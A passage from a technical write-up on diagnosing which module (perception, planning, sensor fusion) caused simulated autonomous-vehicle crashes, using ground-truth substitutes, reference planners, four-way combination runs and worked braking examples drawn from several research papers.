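For perfect tracking, the substitute gives each real detection the identity of the simulator object it overlaps. The engineer must choose how much overlap counts as a match. *Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) requires the overlap to be at least 50% of the two boxes' combined area for vehicles and 30% for pedestrians and cyclists. False detections match no object and keep the identities they had.

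In the running example, the track now reaches an age of 1.0 s at *t* = 1.0 s. The car has covered 15 m and has 45 m left. It needs 37.5 m to stop, so it stops 7.5 m short of the vehicle. The range, the positions and the planner are unchanged, so the broken track was necessary for this crash.

The result of restoring missed objects depends on where the engineer connects the substitute. Suppose the detector did miss the stopped vehicle in the frame at 0.8 s, causing the tracker to drop the track. If the substitute adds the missing detection before the tracker, the track survives and the car stops 7.5 m short. If it adds the object after the tracker, the tracker still drops the track and assigns a new identity at 0.9 s, so the car crashes as before. The engineer could easily conclude from the second rerun that the missed detection was harmless.

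Another partial substitute removes only false detections, which is useful when the car brakes for an object that isn't there and the vehicle behind runs into it. Sometimes the full ground-truth list prevents the crash but no single correction does, so the engineer has to correct two or more kinds of error together.

Testers can also start from a perfect list and add errors. TIER IV's *Configuring Perception Topics* describes separate settings for the probability of missing an object, the spread of position errors and the delay. Using one setting alone shows whether that kind of error is enough to cause a crash when everything else in the list is correct. However, position errors and missed objects share a random number generator, so changing one setting may also change the random values used for the other. TIER IV's *Simple sensor simulator* leaves out sensor noise because the tool tests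 planners and controllers, not perception.

Random errors can be a poor imitation of real ones. Wong and colleagues took 1,000 recorded traffic scenes and compared the trajectories that a planner produced from real and simulated perception and prediction. With perfect input, the planned position three seconds ahead differed by 9.5 cm on average from the one based on real output. With random position errors and randomly dropped objects, it differed by 15.9 cm, even though the share of dropped objects matched the real system's. With output simulated by a neural network that had learned where the real system tends to fail, for example on partly hidden objects, it differed by 5.6 cm. Reusing recorded errors, if they are available, is safer than drawing new ones at random.

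### The pass-through run

The interface that delivers the ground truth can affect the result by itself. A pass-through run tests for this by sending the module's real output through the same interface unchanged. If the interface has no effect, the crash should happen as often as it did without it.

If the failure happens less often in the pass-through run, the interface may be adding delay, losing a field such as velocity uncertainty, or changing the order of messages. Suppose that in the running example the interface numbers objects by position and ignores the tracker's identities. The stopped vehicle then keeps its number when the tracker starts a new track, and the car stops in time even without ground truth. Without a pass-through run, the engineer would wrongly attribute the timely stop to the corrected object list.

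If a crash is intermittent, the pass-through test needs as many runs as any other comparison of failure rates. The main comparison should then be between pass-through and substituted runs, because both include the interface and differ only in the information it delivers. Wan and colleagues do not report a pass-through run, so part of the effect of their substitutes could come from how they connected them.

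A pass-through run cannot reveal mistakes in how the substitute reads the simulator. For example, the simulator may measure a vehicle's position from its rear axle while the driving software uses the centre of its bounding box. The engineer can find such errors by comparing the ground-truth object list with the perception system's list for nearby objects in plain view. A constant difference of a metre or more suggests a conversion error.

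Ground truth can also leak into modules that are supposed to remain real. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) acknowledges that route markers drawn in the simulator for debugging appeared in the camera images given to the driving network. If an engineer displays the true boxes around other cars during a rerun, those boxes could also appear in the camera images and might make the cars easier for the real detector to find.

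### Planners that expect imperfect input

Developers usually tune a planner to the output of real perception, so it may behave oddly when the input is perfect. For example, a planner that averages velocities over several frames to remove jitter might react late to a change that is visible at once in perfect input. Confidence scores may also cause odd behavior, because Pylot's detectors attach one to each object but a simulator has no natural value to send. If the substitute gives every object the maximum score, a planner that brakes harder for more certain detections may make the car brake so hard that the one behind hits it.

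Direct evidence for this is hard to find. The closest is Wong and colleagues' comparison, which used a planner trained on 12,000 recordings of human driving. They describe performance with perfect input as an upper bound on a planner's real-world performance, but their collision counts suggest that this bound is not strict. The planner collided with perfect input in 58% of the scenes where it had collided using real perception and prediction. These shared scenes made up 53% of all scenes with a collision under either input. Together, the two figures imply about one new collision with perfect input for every ten collisions with real input.

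The planner also sometimes chose a different manoeuvre. In one scene, it changed lanes because of a wrong prediction but stayed in its lane when given perfect input. Wong and colleagues did not test whether tuning to noisy input caused any of these differences, and they looked only three seconds ahead.

An engineer can check for the problem by running the substitute on similar scenarios that the car normally completes safely. If the car crashes in those runs, a crash in the substituted rerun of the failed scenario may also be a reaction to perfect input, so it does not show that perception played no part in the original failure. Partial substitutes reduce this risk because they leave most of the input as the planner normally receives it. Perfect tracking, for example, keeps all of the real detector's position errors and confidence scores.

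## Swapping components and reading the result

Once a substitute is ready, the engineer can quickly check whether perception matters in a scenario by running it once with perception that is always right and once with perception that is always wrong.

### Always right and always wrong

Dreossi and colleagues do this with an image classifier, the part of perception that decides whether a picture shows a car. They find the scenarios that meet a requirement φ with each version and subtract one set from the other:

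$$U_{\text{rou}} = U_{\varphi}^{+} \setminus U_{\varphi}^{-}$$

*U*<sub>φ</sub><sup>+</sup> is the set of scenarios that meet the requirement with the perfect classifier, and *U*<sub>φ</sub><sup>−</sup> is the set that meet it with the useless one. The difference, called the region of uncertainty, contains the scenarios that are safe with the perfect classifier but unsafe with the useless one. It excludes scenarios where the car crashes with both classifiers, since better recognition would not have prevented the crash, and scenarios where it crashes with neither, since even constant misrecognition does not cause one.

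Their main case is an emergency braking system in a car that approaches a stationary vehicle from up to 60 m away, at up to 40 mph (18 m/s). A radar with a range of 30 m measures the distance. Beyond that, the system relies on a camera and the classifier, which put it into a warning mode when they detect a vehicle. The classifier can therefore affect the outcome only if the car starts more than 30 m from the stationary vehicle and is moving too fast to avoid a collision by reacting to the radar alone.

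Dreossi and colleagues searched this region for pictures that a real classifier gets wrong. AlexNet, an image-recognition network, often missed vehicles between the two lanes of the road. The team then ran the whole system with such pictures.

| Initial speed | Initial distance | Vehicle's position in the picture | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | Middle | −24.6 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | Middle | −23.9 |
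| 31 mph | 56 m | Middle | −24.4 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | Far right | 9.1 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | Far left | 12.4 |

The score is the robustness, which for this requirement equals the smallest distance to the obstacle in metres. It can be negative because the car can apparently drive through the obstacle in the model. The last two rows have the same speeds and distances as the two rows above them, and only the picture differs. AlexNet's error was therefore necessary for those two crashes.

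Other errors did not change whether the car crashed. Starting from 35 m at 24 mph, 45 m at 25 mph or 50 m at 28 mph, the car stopped with 7 to 10 m to spare despite a misclassified picture. Another network, Inception-v3, failed to recognize a vehicle 4.88 m away, but the radar covers that distance. The car collided at any initial speed of 4 mph or more, just as it did with a perfect classifier.

The two extremes can miss cases in between. Suppose a planner brakes for cars and bicycles alike. If the classifier always labels a stopped vehicle a bicycle, it is always wrong, but the car still stops. If it alternates between the two labels, the track may restart with each change, as happened in the Uber crash, and the car may then hit the vehicle. This scenario lies outside the region of uncertainty even though classification errors can cause a crash in it.

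### Testing one module after another

Wan and colleagues extend the swap to a choice between five modules. Because they have no substitute for planning, they test it by elimination:

1. Replace perception, prediction, control and localization with their substitutes, all at once, and keep the real planner. If the violation persists, name planning and stop.
2. Otherwise, go back to the original software and replace only perception. If the violation disappears, name perception.
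3. If it doesn't, do the same for prediction, then control, then localization, and name the first module whose replacement removes the violation.

This takes at most five reruns if the failure is consistent, and more if it is intermittent. If no single replacement removes the violation, the procedure doesn't identify a faulty module. Wan and colleagues rule this out by assuming that each violation has only one faulty module.

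The first step of the printed pseudocode differs from this description. It replaces prediction, localization and control but leaves perception real. An engineer who followed it would blame planning for every crash that a missed pedestrian caused, because perception would still miss the pedestrian in the rerun. The paper's text calls for replacing all the other modules, and so does the diagram in *Demo*, which Wan, Huai and colleagues published with a short conference demonstration.

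In the demonstration, two stationary objects beside the road make the car stop and never continue. With perfect perception, prediction, localization and control, the car still doesn't finish its route, so the failure is attributed to planning. The planner used a fixed safety margin that made the car stop for objects entirely outside its lane. To find the faulty code, Wan and colleagues compared the lines that ran in a failed planning step with those that ran in a successful one. This narrowed the search from about 400,000 lines to 53, which included the faulty check.

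In the crash at 6 m/s, the first step gives the real planner an unbroken track from 60 m. The car stops 7.5 m short, so the test rules out planning as the cause. The second step replaces only perception, and the car stops again, so the test attributes the crash to perception. The planner discards 0.8 s of evidence when an identity number changes, but this does not affect the result because perfect input never triggers it.

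The order of the later steps can also change which component is blamed. A prediction substitute that takes every object and its path from the scenario file also restores objects that perception missed, so a missed pedestrian could look like a prediction fault if the engineer tested prediction first. Testing perception first avoids this misattribution.

### A benchmark with one fault at a time

Wan and colleagues evaluated the test on real bugs in Apollo and on faults they injected. To find the real bugs, they filtered 9,711 merged code changes for keywords such as "collision" and tried to rebuild scenarios that would trigger the bugs. They succeeded with six and added two bugs from their earlier work. The injected faults, such as a missing object or a wrong steering command, caused crashes in five types of scenario.

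| Faulty module | Real bugs | Injected faults |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 1 | 18 |
| Prediction | 0 | 5 |
| Planning | 7 | 11 |
| Control | 0 | 5 |
| Localization | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 40 |

The test identified the right module in all 48 cases. The eight real bugs are weak evidence of its accuracy, because always answering "planning" would have been right for seven of them, or 87.5%. The injected faults are stronger evidence, since the best constant answer, "perception", would be right for only 45% of them.

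Even so, every case had a single fault, which makes the task much easier. If the rest of the stack can handle the scenario, replacing the faulty module removes the only fault, so the violation should disappear. The perfect score mainly shows that the substitutes work inside a real driving stack and that the reruns were repeatable enough to compare. It doesn't measure how accurate the test would be on crashes found by a falsifier, where several modules may make errors in the same run.

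The labels on the real bugs are also uncertain, because Wan and colleagues took the developers' fix as the correct answer, and developers may repair a problem in one module when another contributed to it. Seegers and colleagues cite a study by Timperley and others of 221 bugs in seven robotics systems, which found that failures often involve several communicating components even when the fix changes a single file.

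A more balanced set of test cases would help. Wang and colleagues built a falsifier that searches for failures in which only one chosen module makes errors. It found an average of 55 such failures for perception, 75 for prediction, 72 for planning and 14 for control. Running the component-level test on these failures would show whether the test can tell the modules apart when no faults are injected, although each failure also has only one faulty module.

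### Rival readings of the same result

Outside a benchmark, the engineer doesn't know whether there is exactly one fault, or even whether the software is at fault, so each result has several possible explanations.

| Result | Possible explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard persists with everything except planning replaced | The planner made an avoidable mistake | See whether a reference planner avoids the crash with the same correct inputs |
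| | No planner could have avoided the crash | Try a reference planner from an earlier starting point |
| | The hazard predicate counts acceptable driving as a failure | Watch the run and apply the predicate to drives known to be safe |
| | The fault lies outside the replaced parts | Correct the map, traffic lights and vehicle settings too |
| | The planner reacts badly to perfect input | Use the same substitutes in scenarios that the car normally completes |
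| Hazard vanishes with perception replaced | Perception made an error that no reasonable planner could handle | Run a reference planner on the real perception output |
| | The planner is too sensitive to an ordinary error | Run the same reference planner and see whether it copes |
| | The substitute reported more than the sensors could detect | Limit it to visible objects and add the real delay |
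| | The failure is intermittent and did not happen this time | Compare repeated pass-through and substituted runs |

A bad hazard predicate is easy to mistake for a planner fault. Wan and colleagues' rule for safe distance applies to every object at every moment. If the margin is 1 m and another driver stops 0.5 m behind the automated car while it waits at a red light, the automated car breaks the rule without moving. No ground-truth substitute removes this violation, so the test attributes it to planning.

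In this test, any failure that the substitutes do not correct counts as a planning failure, even if the fault lies elsewhere. For example, if the map lacks a stop line, the car may drive straight through a junction even with a perfect object list. The planning team will then look for a fault in code that followed the map correctly.

If replacing perception with ground truth removes the hazard, that shows only that perception's output made a difference. Perfect tracking prevents the crash at 6 m/s, but so does braking slightly harder after the track breaks. The swap gives the same result whether we consider 3 m/s² a sensible braking limit or a weakness of the planner.

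### Whether any planner could have avoided the crash

To tell a planner's mistake from an unavoidable crash, the engineer needs a standard for what was possible. Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, get one by giving the last moments before a crash to a different driver. Their planner reads the true state of the traffic from the simulator, so perception plays no part. After a collision, they proceed as follows:

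1. Rewind the simulation to two seconds before the collision, an interval based on human reaction times.
2. Resume with the same planner but different settings. An optimization program tries 100 combinations of three parameters, one for braking and two for how wide an area the planner watches.
3. If none of these avoids the collision, rewind again and resume with a reference planner trained to avoid collisions.

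The other vehicles run their own driving policies again after the rewind, so they can react to what the new planner does.

Full braking would be a simpler reference, but it may cause a crash from behind. The reference planner instead chooses the action *a* that makes a collision least likely in the current state *U*:

$$\pi(U) = \arg\min_{a}\ P(\text{collision} \mid U,\ a \text{ now, then random actions})$$

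A neural network estimates this probability. Every 0.1 s, the planner samples 30 possible actions and takes the one with the lowest estimate. The estimate assumes random driving after the first action, but it is still useful for planning because an action that leaves room for random driving usually leaves room for sensible driving too.

Nishiyama and colleagues ran 15,000 simulations for each of four combinations of traffic scene and behaviour of the other cars. Cars labelled "diverse" drive in more varied ways than those labelled "similar".

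| Scene and other cars | Collisions | Avoidable with new settings | Avoidable only by the reference planner | Neither avoided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car turns right, similar | 100 | 52 | 20 | 28 |
| Oncoming car turns right, diverse | 153 | 75 | 63 | 15 |
| Crossing traffic, similar | 23 | 12 | 0 | 11 |
| Crossing traffic, diverse | 235 | 102 | 53 | 80 |

Neither method prevented 134 of the 511 collisions (26%). The component-level test would classify these crashes as planning failures, because the planner crashed even with perfect information. In one group of them, another car had left its course and driven straight at the automated vehicle.

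In one avoidable crash, a car ahead stopped suddenly while turning a corner. The automated vehicle braked, then accelerated again and hit it because the planner monitored too narrow an angle. A wider angle should have prevented this crash, but Nishiyama and colleagues note that it could affect driving elsewhere. Settings that avoid one crash in hindsight may cause others, so showing that new settings would have avoided a crash doesn't prove that the original settings were wrong.

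"Unavoidable" means only that two particular methods found no way to prevent the crash in the last two seconds before it. The simulated cars drove no faster than 2 m/s and could brake at 1 m/s², so two seconds were enough to stop completely. A car on a motorway at 30 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 3.75 s to stop. A two-second rewind would therefore label as unavoidable some motorway crashes that earlier braking would have prevented.

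The crash at 6 m/s shows how much the starting point matters.

| Rewind before impact | Speed | Distance left | Braking needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 15 m/s | 31.5 m | 3.6 m/s² |
| 2 s | 12 m/s | 18 m | 4.0 m/s² |
| 1 s | 9 m/s | 7.5 m | 5.4 m/s² |
| 0.5 s | 7.5 m/s | 3.4 m | 8.3 m/s² |

A reference planner that can brake at 8 m/s², roughly the limit on a dry road, avoids the crash from any of the first three starting points. If the engineer limits it to the original planner's 3 m/s², it crashes from all four. An engineer who calls a crash "unavoidable" should therefore state the starting point and the braking limit.

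For attribution, the reference planner must also receive the same inputs as the planner under test. Running it first on the correct object list and then on the real perception output tests whether the crash was avoidable and whether a planner could have coped with the perception errors. If the reference planner read the simulator's exact state in the second run, it would have information the original planner never received, so its success couldn't be used to judge the original planner.

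Testers can also rule out unavoidable crashes in advance. *CCTest* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) breaks complex traffic situations down into simple scenarios in which every vehicle has a safe way to drive. The driving software under test controls all the vehicles, so any safety violation indicates a defect in that software. The method found major defects in Apollo, Autoware and the built-in drivers of two simulators. The engineer still has to find out which module is defective, and in which of the vehicles.

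### Swaps inside perception

An engineer who has traced a crash to perception can repeat the method on the parts of the perception system. *Detecting Multi-sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) applies it to sensor fusion, the step that combines estimates from different sensors. The paper studies openpilot, a commercial driver-assistance system in which the camera and radar each estimate the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead.

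Openpilot's default fusion rule generally reports no vehicle ahead if the camera's confidence is 50% or less. In one simulated crash, a car that had collided with another was blocking the road. The radar located the car correctly, but the camera's confidence was 49.9%, so the fusion rule discarded the radar's detection and openpilot drove into the car.

Zhong and colleagues substitute what they call best-sensor fusion, which always passes on the estimate closest to the truth. It uses the simulator's ground truth only to choose between estimates the sensors have already made, so it cannot report a pedestrian whom no sensor detected. This makes it a fairer substitute than a complete object list. If the crash no longer happens with this substitute, the car already had good enough information and the fusion rule failed to use it.

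Delays between the simulator and openpilot also affected whether the car crashed, so swapping the fusion rule and rerunning wasn't enough to show that fusion had caused a crash. Zhong and colleagues therefore made communication between the two programs synchronous and deterministic. To check that nothing else was varying, they reran 100 crashes and 100 clean drives unchanged, and all 200 ended as before. They then reran each crash with best-sensor fusion for roughly the last 2.5 seconds before the collision, and discarded the crashes that still happened.

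They argue that this can miss fusion faults but cannot blame fusion wrongly. It can certainly miss some, because their measure treats a distance estimate as accurate if it is within 4 m of the truth, and an error of that size may be enough to cause a crash even with the best sensor. When the crash persists, both sensors may have been wrong, the planner may have braked too late, or the crash may have been unavoidable. Trying the complete object list next separates sensor error from the other two explanations.

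The claim about wrongful blame holds if blame means only that a different choice of sensor would have prevented the crash. But best-sensor fusion picks the right sensor using ground truth, which a real fusion rule doesn't have. Zhong and colleagues therefore also built an improved rule that works without it, combining the radar and camera estimates and checking for vehicles moving into the lane.

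| Original fusion rule | Distinct crashes attributed to fusion | Avoided by the improved rule |
|---|---|---|
| Openpilot's default | 130 | 110 (85%) |
| A method from MathWorks, based on a Kalman filter | 52 | 27 (52%) |

A Kalman filter combines noisy measurements over time into one estimate. The fusion team has a fix that works at least in the scenarios where the improved rule avoided a crash. In the other 45, the right information was available, but nobody has shown that a fusion rule could have recognized it at the time.

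## When perception and planning both contribute

Replacing one module doesn't show whether the crash also depended on another. To find out, the engineer has to replace perception alone, planning alone, and then both together.

### Four runs instead of two

The smallest design that does this has four combinations. Perception is either real or ground truth, and the planner is either the car's own or a reference planner that receives the same object list. In the crash at 6 m/s, suppose the reference planner also waits until the track is 1.0 s old but then brakes at 6 m/s², twice as hard as the car's own planner.

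| | Car's own planner (3 m/s²) | Reference planner (6 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Real perception | Hits the vehicle at 6 m/s | Stops 12.75 m short |
| Ground-truth perception | Stops 7.5 m short | Stops 26.25 m short |

The reference planner needs 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 m to stop. It starts to brake with 31.5 m left when it uses real perception, and with 45 m left when the track is unbroken.

The car crashes only with the original pair of modules, so this is a joint failure that requires both the broken track and the gentle braking. An engineer who tries ground truth first will see the car stop and attribute the crash to perception, while a colleague who tries the reference planner first will attribute it to planning. Both have run a valid but-for test, but either would be wrong to conclude that the other module made no difference.

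Given that the original run crashed, the other three combinations can be read as follows.

| Ground-truth perception only | Reference planner only | Both | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | Crashes | Stops | A perception error that the reference planner could not handle |
| Crashes | Stops | Stops | A planner weakness that matters even with correct perception |
| Stops | Stops | Stops | Joint failure |
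| Crashes | Crashes | Stops | Overdetermined failure |
| Crashes | Crashes | Crashes | A crash that this reference planner cannot avoid, or a fault elsewhere |

In the three remaining patterns, at least one replacement alone prevents the crash, but both together do not. This suggests the replacements interfere with each other. For example, a reference planner with correct input may brake the car so early that the vehicle behind hits it.

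If the crash is intermittent, each combination needs repeated runs. Thirty runs of each of the four combinations make 120 runs, which would take about 11 hours at 5.6 minutes per run, the time Amini and colleagues' runs with Pylot took. The number of combinations doubles with each added module, reaching 32 for five modules. Testing each module alone and every pair requires 15 combinations, which is enough to find any failure that involves at most two modules.

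### When neither correction is enough

Another car travels at 15 m/s towards a vehicle stopped 60 m ahead. Its planner starts to brake 1 s after the vehicle appears on the object list. The sensors have a clear view, but real perception doesn't list the vehicle until it is 30 m away, and the planner brakes at only 2 m/s². The ground-truth substitute lists the vehicle from 60 m, and the reference planner brakes at 6 m/s².

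| | Car's own planner (2 m/s²) | Reference planner (6 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Real perception | Hits the vehicle at 12.8 m/s | Hits the vehicle at 6.7 m/s |
| Ground-truth perception | Hits the vehicle at 6.7 m/s | Stops 26.25 m short |

The car covers 15 m while the planner waits, so it starts to brake with 15 m left with real perception and 45 m left with ground truth. With ground truth and the car's own planner, *v*² = 225 − 2 × 2 × 45 = 45, so *v* = 6.7 m/s. With real perception and the reference planner, *v*² = 225 − 2 × 6 × 15 = 45, so the speed is the same.

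This failure is overdetermined. The late detection is enough to cause a crash even if the planner brakes three times as hard, and the weak braking is enough even if perception is perfect. Wan and colleagues' test attributes the failure to planning in its first step and stops, so it finds the planner's fault but misses the one in perception. If the planning team then raises the braking limit to 6 m/s² and reruns the scenario, the car still crashes.

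The same test cannot identify a cause when two modules, such as perception and prediction, each have a fault sufficient to cause the crash, because no single replacement prevents it.

Recording the impact speed as well as the verdict helps, because a predicate that reports only "collision" would show no benefit from either correction alone. Each one by itself lowers the impact speed from 12.8 to 6.7 m/s, which removes 73% of the impact energy.

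The two examples differ only in how much stopping distance the car lacks. The spare distance is the distance left when braking starts minus the distance needed to stop.

| | Joint failure | Overdetermined failure |
|---|---|---|
| Spare distance in the original run | −6 m | −41.25 m |
| Gain from ground-truth perception | 13.5 m | 30 m |
| Gain from the reference planner | 18.75 m | 37.5 m |
| Spare distance with both | 26.25 m | 26.25 m |

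In the joint failure, each gain is larger than the 6 m shortfall. In the overdetermined failure, neither gain covers the 41.25 m shortfall, but their sum does. The gains add up exactly because better perception changes only where braking starts, and the reference planner changes only the braking distance. They may not add up exactly in a real stack, because harder braking also changes the camera's subsequent images.

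A small change to the scenario can therefore turn one kind of failure into the other. In the next table, only the car's initial speed varies. The broken track, the wait and the two braking limits are the same as in the crash at 6 m/s.

| Initial speed | Original software | Ground-truth perception | Reference planner | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 m/s | Stops 0.7 m short | Stops | Stops | Stops |
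| 15 m/s | Hits at 6.0 m/s | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| 17 m/s | Hits at 11.1 m/s | Hits at 5.6 m/s | Stops | Stops |
| 18 m/s | Hits at 13.0 m/s | Hits at 8.5 m/s | Hits at 3.8 m/s | Stops |

The same two weaknesses produce no crash at 14 m/s, a joint failure at 15, a crash that only a better planner prevents at 17, and an overdetermined failure at 18. A falsifier that varies the speed could report any of the three crashes. Each attribution therefore applies only to the scenario tested, and an engineer who wants to know what to repair should run the four combinations on several nearby scenarios.

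### Why one score per module is not enough

It is tempting to summarize the four runs as a share of the blame for each module. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, does this by averaging what each contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could join. Let *w*(*S*) be 1 if correcting the modules in the set *S* prevents the crash, and 0 if it doesn't. With two modules there are two orders, so perception's share is

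$$\phi_{\text{perc}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[w(\{\text{perc}\}) - w(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[w(\{\text{perc}, \text{plan}\}) - w(\{\text{plan}\})\big]$$

In the joint failure, correcting perception prevents the crash if the engineer does it first and adds nothing if the engineer has already corrected planning:

$$\phi_{\text{perc}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

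In the overdetermined failure, correcting perception achieves nothing alone but prevents the crash once planning is correct:

$$\phi_{\text{perc}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Planning also gets one half in both cases, so the scores don't distinguish the two failures. Fixing either module prevents the joint failure, but preventing the overdetermined failure requires fixing both.

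A third number, the interaction *w*({perc, plan}) − *w*({perc}) − *w*({plan}) + *w*(∅), distinguishes the two cases. It is −1 for the joint failure and +1 for the overdetermined one. But an engineer who reports three numbers might as well report the results of the three reruns, which are easier to understand.

### Whether two faults are too rare to matter

Wan and colleagues defend their single-fault assumption by arguing that exceptions are extremely unlikely. Waymo's cars had driven up to 18,000 miles without a disengagement (the automated system giving up control). From this they infer that the chance of triggering a particular bug within one mile is below 1/18,000, and that the chance of two independent faults causing the same violation approaches 1/18,000², or one in 324 million.

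The calculation multiplies the two probabilities as if both faults were independent, random events, but many planner weaknesses are always present. The planner in the running example always brakes at 3 m/s², so if the tracker breaks a track at a critical moment once in 18,000 miles, both conditions hold once in 18,000 miles. Intermittent faults may still share a cause. Heavy rain, for instance, can delay detection and lengthen the braking distance.

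The disengagement rate also counts only problems that the whole vehicle could not handle, so it leaves out the many errors a module may make for which other modules compensate. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Pham, Yang and Yang, 2024) tested Apollo in scenes generated by a fuzzer, a program that repeatedly mutates test cases, and found that its combined camera and lidar detection had a median recall of 0.6. In half of the runs, it missed at least 40% of the objects on average. Those scenes are harder than ordinary roads, but a falsifier looks for scenes like them.

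Finally, the argument concerns the share of all miles that involve two faults, whereas the engineer needs the share of crashes. Suppose two errors each occur independently in 1% of simulated runs. Runs with just one of the errors crash one time in 1,000, because the rest of the stack usually copes, but runs with both crash half the time. Out of a million runs, about 19,800 contain exactly one error, and about 20 of those crash. Another 100 contain both errors, and 50 of those crash. Both errors are therefore present in one run out of 10,000 but in about 70% of the crashes. These numbers are invented, but in any system, tolerating single errors well will raise the share of crashes that involve both.

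The assumption that a single module is at fault is still common. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* accepts that multiple causes are statistically improbable, but lists the assumption as a limitation of current tools and suggests analyzing several modules at once. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) presents a newer tool that also returns one suspected module, though it checks whether a module's abnormal behaviour explains the failure or only passes on, or compensates for, an error made elsewhere.

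### Counting module errors before a crash

Wang and colleagues provide the best available counts of how many modules make errors before a crash. They assign a failure to a module only if no other module makes an error, which leaves 48% of AVFuzzer's failures (47 of 98) and 72% of BehAVExplor's (190 of 265) unassigned. Several modules typically made errors before the unassigned collisions.

To detect errors, they compare the output of each module with a standard and apply a threshold.

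| Module | What the checker measures | Error if above |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Mismatch between detected and true boxes, with nearer objects counting more | 0.5 |
| Prediction | Largest distance between predicted and true positions, after allowing for perception's position error | 0.1 |
| Planning | Number of points where the planned path meets the predicted path of a detected object | 0 |
| Control | Deviation of the car's next position and speed from the plan | 0.05 |

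The prediction and planning checkers judge each module by the input it received. A planner that steers into a pedestrian has made no error by this standard if perception never reported the pedestrian. Judging modules this way has the same purpose as running a reference planner on the real object list.

An error can cross a threshold without contributing to the crash. Wang and colleagues took 100 drives that had gone normally, added random noise to the output of one module and repeated each experiment three times. Resizing or shifting the detected boxes by up to 10% made 3% of the drives fail on average, and changes of up to 50% made 19% fail. Moving the points of the planned path by up to 0.1 m made 3% fail, and moving them by up to 0.5 m made 31% fail. The prediction checker's threshold is about the size of the smallest prediction errors they tried, which rarely led to a failure. A crash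 can easily contain an error of that size by coincidence.

The perception checker also has a problem of its own. Its printed formula is

$$\delta^{\text{perc}} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{D - d_n}{D}\cdot \text{IoU}_n$$

where *N* is the number of detected objects, *D* is the perception range, *d<sub>n</sub>* is the distance to object *n*, and IoU is the overlap of the detected and true boxes as a share of their combined area. Suppose perception reports three cars with perfect boxes, one in contact with the vehicle and two at 80% of the range. The weights are 1, 0.2 and 0.2, so δ = 1 − 1.4/3 = 0.53, and the checker reports an error although there is none. Conversely, the sum runs over detected objects, so an object that perception misses entirely does not raise the score. If the program follows the formula, it may overcount some perception errors and overlook others.

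In practice, the checkers also use only the last 0.5 s before the collision, although the method's definition of a single-module failure covers the whole run. In the crash at 6 m/s, this window starts at 4.4 s, long after the tracker lost the vehicle at 0.8 s. By then, perception reports the vehicle correctly, but the planned path runs into it. If prediction and control are also free of errors, the method attributes this joint failure to planning. Wan and colleagues' test attributes it to perception.

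Wang and colleagues checked their single-module verdicts by replaying each failure with the blamed module corrected from its first error in the window onwards. The collision disappeared in 89.2% of the perception failures and 89.3% of the prediction failures. They explain the remaining collisions by noting that correct input does not guarantee safe decisions downstream. If that is the reason, the planner contributed as well. Alternatively, the correction may have come too late. A car at 10 m/s is 5 m from a stationary obstacle half a second before impact, but needs 6.25 m to stop when braking at 8 m/s².

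Wang and colleagues used immediate braking as a substitute for a perfect planner or controller, and the reruns prevented every planning and control failure. This doesn't show that perception played no part in those failures, because early enough braking can also prevent a crash that began with a perception error, as the reference planner does in the running example.

Wang and colleagues suggest that correcting one module might restore normal driving in some of the 237 failures not attributed to a single module, and they plan to study failures with several faulty modules. Running the four combinations on these 237 failures would show how many are joint or overdetermined and how many have one cause plus a harmless error.

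### Chains of errors in Apollo

Pham and colleagues give concrete examples of perception and planning problems in the same crash. Their fuzzer adds, removes, moves and turns pedestrians and vehicles in a simulated street in order to expose weaknesses in Apollo's perception. From 1,200 runs of five seconds, they selected dangerous ones, let them continue for up to 45 seconds and examined the bad outcomes by hand. They describe eight collisions, one unnecessary stop and four runs in which the car failed to reach its destination. (These add up to 13, although they give the total as 11.)

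In one group of collisions, Apollo planned a path close to a pedestrian it hadn't detected. According to its documentation, Apollo plans around pedestrians it detects more than 15 m away, and at closer range it stops temporarily if one is on its path. In these collisions, it missed the pedestrian at close range too. Pham and colleagues hold both perception and planning responsible, because a path that passes very close to a person is dangerous even when Apollo detects them. At high speed, the car may wobble in a turn and hit them.

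The runs that missed the destination also involved both modules. Apollo detected a pedestrian only at close range, after it had chosen its path. It slowed down in time, but then followed the pedestrian instead of waiting for them to pass. The car ended up in the wrong lane, and in one run it hit the pavement. Either earlier detection or a planner that waited might have prevented this.

In another collision, Apollo detected a pedestrian in only 45% of frames for four seconds. Detection became reliable about half a second before impact, too late to avoid the collision. A perception checker that looked only at that last half-second would have found almost nothing wrong, so checking only a short window before a crash can be misleading.

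Pham and colleagues conclude that the cause is often "a chain of failures instead of a single source". They inspected recordings but did not correct one module at a time, so their examples are good candidates for joint failures but not proven ones. In their clearest example of a single cause, Apollo hit a deer that it never detected, but avoided the collision when they replaced the deer with a pedestrian of normal height.

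### Corrections that bring no improvement

None of the driving studies described here corrected modules in combination on a large set of failures, but a study of image captioning did something similar. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) examined a system in which a visual detector lists words for an image, a language model turns them into possible captions, and a reranker chooses the best one. Paid online workers corrected the output of one component, the remaining components ran on the corrected output, and other workers rated the resulting caption.

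| Corrected output | Satisfactory captions (1,000 images) |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

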